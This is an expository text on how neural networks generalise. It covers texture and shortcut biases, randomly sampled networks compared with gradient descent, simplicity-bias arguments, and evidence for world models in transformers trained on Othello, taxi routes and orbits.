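People recognise objects mainly by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks do the same. They used a style-transfer program to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They used only source images that all four standard networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each cue when there was no conflict. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

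| Viewer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | about 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a random painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the resulting images. Texture no longer predicted the class, and the same architecture learned to use shape.

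Ordinary ImageNet encourages the use of texture because local texture predicts the class well. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for the full network. On restyled images, the limited version scored 10.0 percent and the full network 79.0 percent. On ordinary ImageNet, a network can therefore lower its loss a long way without combining distant parts of the picture. Shape can still help, since a network trained on both kinds of image, and then briefly on ordinary ones, slightly outperformed the standard ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, with 76.7 percent of its first guesses correct compared with 76.1 percent.

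In Hermann and Lampinen's images, however, networks relied more on shape than on texture, so convolutional networks have no fixed bias toward texture. Which feature a network relies on depends on how strongly each one predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the particular images.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. A shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature, the one the designer wants the network to use.

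In the main experiments, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time and the shortcut between 50 and 90 percent. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its part of the input by a constant, then trained networks on 3,200 examples. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, since even that classifier makes some use of a correlated feature. When the constant was large enough, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the more reliable core feature. When the shortcut was amplified 64-fold and was right 85 percent of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward it than shallow ones.

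Linear models were relatively unbiased in these experiments, although the linear model in the starvation example strongly favoured the larger number. The results probably differ because each feature in the starvation example always predicts the label correctly, so many settings of the weights classify perfectly and the result depends on which one training reaches. Here the classes overlap, so a linear model has a single best solution. Multiplying an input by ten divides its best weight by ten and changes nothing else.

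Hermann and colleagues derived that a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has μ = 1.04. By this rule, the network becomes more sensitive to the weaker feature if that feature is amplified 1.24 times as much as the stronger one. The rule predicts the direction of the bias better than its size, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative and the proof replaces the true kernel with a quadratic approximation.

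In images, a simple counterpart to availability is the number of pixels an object covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network favoured the object that covered more pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. This may be why classifiers often rely on backgrounds. In photographs of land and water birds, the kind of bird matched the label 99 percent of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell sharply, much more than it would for the best classifier. Removing patches of background, enlarging the bird and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on those birds.

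*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects these results to the theory of the fast and slow waves by identifying shortcuts, mainly for linear networks, with the components that have the largest λ. A network therefore learns shortcuts first for the same reason that it learns slow waves first. The paper's measure of availability rose when the shortcut predicted the label more reliably, which suggests that a feature's availability and its reliability are hard to separate outside purpose-built data. The measure also failed to detect a second shortcut that the network learned later than the first.

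### Recovering the unused feature

A network may still represent a feature that does not affect its output. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which only one of the three features predicted the label. Probes could still decode the other two with above-chance accuracy, though less accurately than before training. Shah and colleagues measured only whether the output changed, so their findings do not rule out useful information in the hidden layers.

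Last-layer retraining freezes every layer except the last, then trains a new output layer on a smaller set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If some hidden units respond to the bird and others to the background, the new layer can give weight to the bird units and ignore the background units. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reported in a 2022 paper that this is enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations. In such cases, gradient descent had learned the core feature but given it too little influence on the answer.

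Retraining can recover only the features that reach the last hidden layer. In AlexNet, Hermann and Lampinen's probes decoded every feature less accurately from the later, fully connected layers than from the last convolutional layer. Retraining also requires someone to know what the shortcut is, or at least to find images where it fails, which supply the information that the original training set lacked.

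How easily a probe can decode a feature is also an imperfect measure of the feature's importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a follow-up to Hermann and Lampinen's work, reports that several properties besides a feature's usefulness affect how a network represents it.

### Data, optimiser and size

Changing the data is the most direct way to change the preference, as the restyled photographs showed. Adding data from a different source is less certain to help. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet still relied on the backgrounds of the bird photographs. Balancing the data is not a complete remedy either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when the groups in a dataset are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut,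 because one group's images are more complex for the network than another's.

In the two-number example, sign descent, which Adam resembles for much of a typical run, raises both weights equally, so at a score of 5 the contributions are 3.75 and 1.25 instead of 4.5 and 0.5. But this corrects only for the size of the inputs, whereas a banded feature is hard to use because it requires a nonlinear function. Shah and colleagues found the same exclusive reliance on the simplest feature with several optimisers, as well as with weight decay and dropout. On the dataset with the unreliable linear feature, a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help either, because they all ignored the same features.

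Size alone did not remove the preference for simple features in these experiments. The network with 2,000 hidden units had ample capacity for the banded features, and greater depth increased the reliance on amplified shortcuts. But the networks were small and the tasks mostly artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers demonstrated the extreme form of the bias on partly synthetic images because features are hard to define in natural ones. All the networks were also trained by some form of gradient descent, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether gradient descent causes the preference or whether most networks that fit the data would share it.

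## Networks found by random sampling instead of gradient descent

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests whether gradient descent causes the preference for simple features by finding networks without it. The procedure, called guess and check, draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and draws again if it does not. Since it never uses a gradient, any preference among the networks it accepts must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

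Researchers drew each weight of a LeNet, an early convolutional network, uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The network had more than 10,000 weights, and its task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 training images. LeNet can fit these training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly sampled networks that fit the training images were about as accurate on the test images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and much more accurate than linear models.

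This comparison covers only networks with similar losses. A ReLU network that already classifies correctly can lower its loss just by enlarging its weights, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled every layer to the same length before computing the loss. In their slides for the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping by loss, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

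### Why simple functions may fill more of the weight space

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the weight space than those that do not.

A single unit shows how such an imbalance can arise. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and each of w₁, w₂ and b is −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings of w₁, w₂ and b, 12 always output 0, four always output 1, and the other 11 each compute a different function. If the training set gives the answer 0 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, 13 settings fit. Twelve of these always output 0, and one outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Guess and check therefore predicts 0 for the input 11 in 12 cases out of 13, although both functions fit the training set equally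 well. That prediction is wrong if the true rule is to output 1 only when both inputs are 1.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied larger networks in 2019, including some with seven binary inputs. Some functions turned up repeatedly in their random draws. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, so if all were equally likely, no feasible number of draws would produce the same one twice. The researchers related a function's probability to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's table of outputs. A very short program can print a table of 128 zeros, but a program that prints a typical random table has to contain the table itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they estimated it by compressing the table. Probability tended to fall exponentially as the estimate rose. The theory behind this gives only an upper limit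 on probability, so a complicated function must be rare, but a simple one can be rare too.

A short calculation connects volume to generalisation. Suppose the target function takes up a share p of the weight space. A network with an error rate above ε gets n independent examples right with probability less than e^(−εn), so the bad networks that survive take up less than e^(−εn) of the space on average. The target always survives. The probability that guess and check accepts a bad network is therefore at most

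e^(−εn) / p

If p is 2⁻²⁰, about 370 examples are enough to make an error rate above 5 percent less than 1 percent likely. If p is 2⁻²⁰⁰, it takes about 2,900. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, which is why a huge network could generalise from few examples. (Finding the target by guessing is another matter, since it can take up to 1/p draws on average.)

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, a randomly sampled network of width W and depth D that fits the data exactly has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof constructs a large volume of weight settings for which the big network computes nearly the same function as the small one. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while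 the big network has about nine million weights. The guarantee is much weaker when some labels are wrong. With a fixed share of false labels and a depth that grows with the training set, the bound is roughly W times that share, so at a width of 1,000 it is uninformative once about one label in a thousand is false.

These results describe random sampling, and SGD might tend to find different functions. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD and random sampling each arrive at a particular function, among functions that fit the data. They found a close match, but they estimated the frequencies for random sampling with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In 2025 they reported that the bias towards simple functions weakens, and generalisation gets worse, when the random weights put a network into a "chaotic" regime. So this bias depends on the distribution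 of the weights as well as on the architecture.

### Width, depth and the starting weights

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment and traced the agreement between the two methods to poor starting weights for SGD. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. Weights of this size make the network's outputs large, so the gradient almost vanishes once the network classifies the training images correctly, and learning stops early. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess and check did not benefit, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a constant does not change which class scores highest.

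They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So, at least for small training sets, gradient descent has a substantial bias of its own towards networks that generalise better.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Widening them improved the networks found by SGD and enlarged their margins but barely changed those found by guess and check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Adding layers made the guess-and-check networks worse, and the SGD networks either got worse too or stayed level, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. The training sets had at most 32 images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

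Theory gives a clearer case against the volume hypothesis. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), a study of matrix factorisation, proves that generalisation under guess and check falls to chance as the width grows, but improves with depth. A 2-by-2 table W₂W₁ with one missing cell shows the effect of width. With one hidden unit, the table has rank one, so three non-zero cells determine the fourth. With many hidden units, each cell is a sum of many small random terms, and the four cells behave like independent Gaussian variables, so fitting three gives no information about the fourth. Gradient descent from small initial weights favours low rank even when the matrices are wide, so in this setting the useful preference comes from gradient descent.

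### From 30 training images to 600

Guess and check is impractical for much larger training sets, because with ten classes, random answers would fit 600 labels once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead estimates how many weight settings produce each pair of training and test accuracies, in networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. It uses the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. The algorithm accepts a change with probability min(1, g/g′), where g and g′ are its current estimates for the old and new pairs. Each visit to a pair raises its estimate, which makes the walk more likely to move to pairs that fewer weight settings produce. When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

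The table compares the test accuracy of typical exact fits with that of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, for the smallest of the three architectures. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
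| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap on MNIST shrinks from 30 points to 13.5, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as data grow. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used simulation methods from molecular dynamics on larger training sets. In many of their models, typical networks with low training loss generalised as well as or better than networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one example the typical networks lost their advantage when the networks were wide.

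The MNIST figures support this conclusion less well when one compares error rates. The random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether random sampling catches up therefore depends on the dataset and on how one measures the gap. Also, 600 images is still a small training set.

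### Step size and the edge of stability

The step size in gradient descent can itself favour some solutions. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is approximately ½λw², where λ is the curvature and w is the displacement from the minimum. A step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Training therefore cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature exceeds 2/η in any direction.

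In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that networks trained with full-batch gradient descent typically reach this limit. The largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. The loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. This behaviour, called the edge of stability, is one of the simple empirical laws that Simon and colleagues cite as evidence for an emerging theory of deep learning.

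The chain of two weights shows how instability can lead to a flatter solution. With the loss ½(pq − 1)², all exact fits satisfy pq = 1, and the largest curvature at each is p² + q². Suppose training starts at (6, 0.17), next to an exact fit with a curvature of about 36. With a step size of 0.05, the stability limit on the curvature is 40, and training settles at that fit. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, so the product pq overshoots 1 by more and more. Each step also multiplies p² − q² by 1 − η²(pq − 1)², where η is the step size, so large errors bring the two weights closer in size. After about ten steps the swings die down, and training settles near (0.52, 1.94), where the curvature is about 4. In Cohen's networks, the curvature tends to rise again after such a drop, which keeps it near the limit.

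All the exact fits of this chain compute the same function, but step size can affect what larger networks learn. Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that large steps in SGD lead to low-rank features. Guess and check has no equivalent bias.

### Flat minima

Many researchers have suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes how others used this idea to explain why SGD often generalises better with small batches than with large ones. A flat minimum also fills more of the weight space than a sharp one, so random sampling is more likely to find it.

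Curvature alone cannot explain why some networks generalise well. The weights (6, 1/6) and (1, 1) in the chain compute the same function, but the curvature is 36 at the first point and 2 at the second. Similarly, in a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in 2017 to construct sharp minima that generalise well. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the link between flatness and generalisation as fairly robust despite such counterexamples, whereas Peleg and Hein call its relevance unclear. Flatness could still correlate with generalisation among networks trained in similar ways, but that would not show that flatness causes good generalisation.

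The evidence on batch noise is similarly mixed. Geiping and colleagues showed in 2022 that full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation can perform about as well as SGD. In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Good generalisation does not require noise from random batches, though the noise may help in some settings.

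### A soft preference for simplicity

The source of a simplicity bias, whether gradient descent or the architecture, is a separate question from whether such a bias would explain generalisation. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in a 2025 position paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that it would. In his view, a model can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise well given only a flexible set of functions, a loss that penalises poor fit, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit, which is soft in that it rules no function out.

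For example, suppose a learner must fit a curve y = ax + bx² through the point (1, 1), and it chooses the fit that minimises a² + 100b². It gets a of about 0.99 and b of about 0.01, which is nearly a straight line and predicts about 2.02 at x = 2. If it minimises a² + b² instead, it gets a = b = ½ and predicts 3. But if the data also include the point (2, 4), the learner chooses the parabola y = x², because that is the only curve of this form that passes through both points.

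Wilson supports his view with a standard bound. Before seeing the data, give each function h a prior probability P(h), with larger values for simpler functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then has an error rate on new examples of at most

training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, a function that fits them all and has a 1,000-bit description, so that P(h) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, has an error rate of at most 8.4 percent. The random labels that Zhang and colleagues gave to CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits to describe. For a function that stores them, the bound is above 100 percent and so places no limit on the error rate. The formula is therefore consistent with a network generalising in the first case and memorising in the second.

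### What the theorems connect to generalisation

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn reply in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that such accounts are incomplete. The classical theorems of learning theory concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is low, the training error of every function in the class is probably close to its true error, whatever the source of the data. A class of ten very complicated functions has low capacity, whereas the class of functions sin(αx) has infinite capacity even though it has only one adjustable number, α.

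Networks that fit random labels do not meet the conditions of these theorems. If noise in the data gives even the best possible classifier an error rate of q, a network with zero training error has a true error of at least q. Any bound on the difference between the two errors must then be at least q, however large the training set.

The newer explanations therefore appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Multiplication modulo a prime, for example, looks regular only when one sorts the numbers by exponent. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, as the classical theorems do for classes of functions. In their view, using the name "Occam's razor" obscures a substantive assumption that some functions suit the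 data better than others.

They are aware of bounds like Wilson's, and answer that these are tight only if the functions that fit the data are also probable under the chosen prior. This is correct, but one can check whether the condition holds for a given network. Anyone who fixes a code in advance and then compresses a trained network to 1,000 bits without losing accuracy can apply the bound, which assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one source. The bound works because few functions have short descriptions, so it still relies on the size of a class. It cannot explain why a short description that fits the data exists. As Sterkenburg and colleagues say, explaining that requires an assumption about the data.

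A bolder hypothesis is that deep learning succeeds because it finds short programs. Wilson describes networks as biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity, as do Mingard and colleagues, and both relate this bias to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives shorter programs more weight. The circuits for modular addition are a good example of a compact rule. But networks failed to learn some rules with short descriptions, such as parity over many unknown bits and the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. If networks are biased towards short descriptions, it must be in a language in which these functions have long descriptions. Nobody has specified that language for deep networks in general, and Simon and colleagues list a general measure of their complexity as an open problem.

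### Three assumptions that could fill the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simple functions but endorse none. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption too strong to be credible when stated so generally. They add that citing the success of machine learning as evidence for it would get the explanation backwards, because that success is what needs explaining. The parity results also show that a world with short laws can contain tasks that gradient descent cannot learn, so simple laws alone would not explain why networks succeed.

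Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they collect and sort it. This is plausible for MNIST, whose digits are centred and equal in size, and for CIFAR-10, where each photograph belongs to one of ten tidy classes. The explanation has to cover the labels too, because generalisation disappeared when Zhang and colleagues randomised them and left the photographs unchanged. Curation can be at most part of the explanation, because language models train successfully on text gathered from the internet, where Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that one can hardly speak of data construction.

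The remaining option is to look for assumptions that hold in particular domains. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have characteristic correlations among many pixels and statistics that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat because it replaces one general principle with a separate investigation for each domain.

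The experiments nevertheless support this approach best. In linear models, fitting noise is harmless only if the variances of the inputs meet certain conditions, and when images have several predictive features, a preference for the simplest one can make a classifier less accurate. Local assumptions are also easier to test. For example, experiments with artificial images like those of Refinetti and colleagues could show whether the correlations that Batterman and Woodward describe are enough for a network to generalise.

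## Predicting games, routes and orbits one step at a time

Many sequences depend on something that they never show directly. For example, the legal moves in a board game depend on where the pieces stand, but a written list of moves does not include the board. A network trained on such lists receives only the moves so far, and its loss measures how well it predicts the next one. Researchers call a network's internal representation of the process that generates its data a world model, and they disagree about how often training on prediction produces one.

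### How tracking a hidden state lowers the loss

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. It outputs 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise outputs 0. After each output, it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. An observer who sees only the outputs starts by giving each state a probability of 0.5. If the first output is 1, the probability of A rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The process may then switch, which brings the probability down to 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or 0.69. The next output is therefore 1 with probability 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2, or 0.68.

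A belief state is the observer's set of probabilities for the hidden states. A count of the ones seen so far cannot replace it, because the order of the outputs also affects the prediction. After 0 and then 1, the next output is 1 with probability 0.60, but after 1 and then 0 the probability is 0.43. The belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so a network that updates it correctly reaches the lowest possible loss.

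Most of the reduction in loss comes from using the most recent output. A predictor that ignores past outputs has an average loss of 0.993 bits. Using the last output lowers it to 0.928, and using the last two lowers it only a little further, to 0.921.

### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers. One of their processes has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The belief states that can occur form a fractal. After training a transformer to predict the next token, the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the correct belief state. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs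 and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting method.

Another process outputs two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, then repeats. The first bit doesn't affect the odds for the second, but it helps determine the third. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer represented such histories differently even when they gave the same next-token prediction. The distances between its internal codes for different histories matched the distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for.) For the distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31.

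Training a network to predict the next token can preserve information about later tokens, because each later token eventually becomes the next one. The final layer needs less of this information, since it only has to give the current prediction. In the exclusive-or process, researchers could recover the belief states only by combining activity from all the layers.

Good prediction does not require a linear representation of the belief states. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without one. The linear representation in the trained transformers therefore depends on what gradient descent found as well as on the task. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers used the belief states, and the processes they studied had at most five hidden states.

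### A board inside a network

The board game Othello is a much larger test. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was an arbitrary symbol for a square, so the network was given no information about the rules or the layout of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorising whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

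They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 25 percent on the random network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activity during a game until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12 per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

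In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white, while the network represents whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75 percent to 99.6 percent. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute. The network's representation also suits the task's symmetry, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled this way.

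Because the code is linear, Nanda and colleagues could edit it by adding a single direction to the activity at each layer. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

Later work tested other architectures and sizes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the task with seven families of language model and compared their internal representations. It presents this comparison as more direct evidence for a shared model of the board.

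### What probes can prove

An accurate probe shows that the network's activity contains enough information to work out the board. But the list of moves also contains that information, and a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the board from the moves on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the original nonlinear probes. The same probes did badly on the random network, which partly answers the objection. The linear probes answer it better because they can do so little computation of their own.

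A probe that fails proves less still. The linear probes for colour did badly although the board was available in another code.

An accurate linear probe shows only a correlation, and the network might never use the information the probe reads. The editing experiments show that the Othello network does use its representation of the board, but not that it relies on this alone to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often represented all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, simpler rules may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these endgames, so the network probably combines several methods.

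### Valid turns and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual tests are too easy. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A predictor that gives all seven columns equal probability, regardless of what is on the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions.

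One study trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and then a list of compass directions such as north or south-east. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. For all three, nearly 100 percent of the predicted next turns were valid, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91 percent of the time. On new pairs of start and destination, 97 percent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

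The researchers then tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are valid for both. A network passes the compression test if it accepts the same sampled continuations after each route. It accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 percent. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations. It takes the continuations that are valid after only one of the routes and measures how many of them the network accepts after that route but not after the other. Finally, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random valid ones to simulate detours.

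| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted each network's routes. Even the map for the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Isolated errors could not explain this, because when the researchers randomly altered turns in correct routes to match the network's error rate, the resulting map was much more accurate.

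### A good map with a weak sense of position

A network that produces incoherent routes may still have a coherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks. From the activity at one layer, they could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also replaced the code for the current intersection with that of one next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination. It did so in 8 percent of cases when they used the codes of random intersections, and never when they left the code unchanged.

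The network failed mainly because it confused one intersection with another. The codes for some 4,500 intersections share a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles. The activity for one intersection therefore partly matches the codes of others. If the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is valid only there. Many of these confusions do no harm, because intersections with the same valid turns tend to have similar codes.

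The signal for the taxi's current position was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up 0.1 percent of states in training but 5.4 percent of states in the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position to the network's activity after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. In the test that imposed the worst possible valid turn three quarters of the time, the same change raised success from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. Many routes still failed, so the weak signal explains only some of the failures.

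This reply works only for the network trained on random walks. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 12.7 and 17.1 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy. The earlier probe counted correct answers over all examples, which is an easier standard. The shortest-route networks did represent the compass direction of the destination. On a shortest route, that direction and some knowledge of nearby streets are usually enough to predict the next step.

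### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also acquires Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, for a total of 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

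To find out what the network had learned, the researchers trained it further on small new tasks and looked at how it generalised to other inputs. The idea, which draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, is that a learner's predictions for inputs it hasn't seen reveal its bias. A network with a bias towards Newtonian mechanics should do well at new tasks that depend on masses, velocities and distances.

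One task was to predict the force on a planet in our solar system after training on 1 percent of the true forces, and the network's predictions were poor. The researchers also trained the network on force sizes in 10,000 systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve the distance. The search found the correct law every time for a simpler model that received the true masses, velocities and positions as inputs.

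The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force depends on the planet's mass, which the simpler model received directly. The orbit contains almost no information about that mass, because the mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration towards a much heavier sun. But this cannot explain all the errors. A planet's mass is constant along its orbit, so the predicted force should at least have varied as 1/r².

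Prediction does not need the force. For a planet on a circular orbit around a sun at the origin, which turns through an angle θ between observations, the next position is

r(t+1) = 2 cos θ · r(t) − r(t−1)

and a network can estimate θ from earlier positions. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, but a long enough record still allows a network to fit the curve and continue it.

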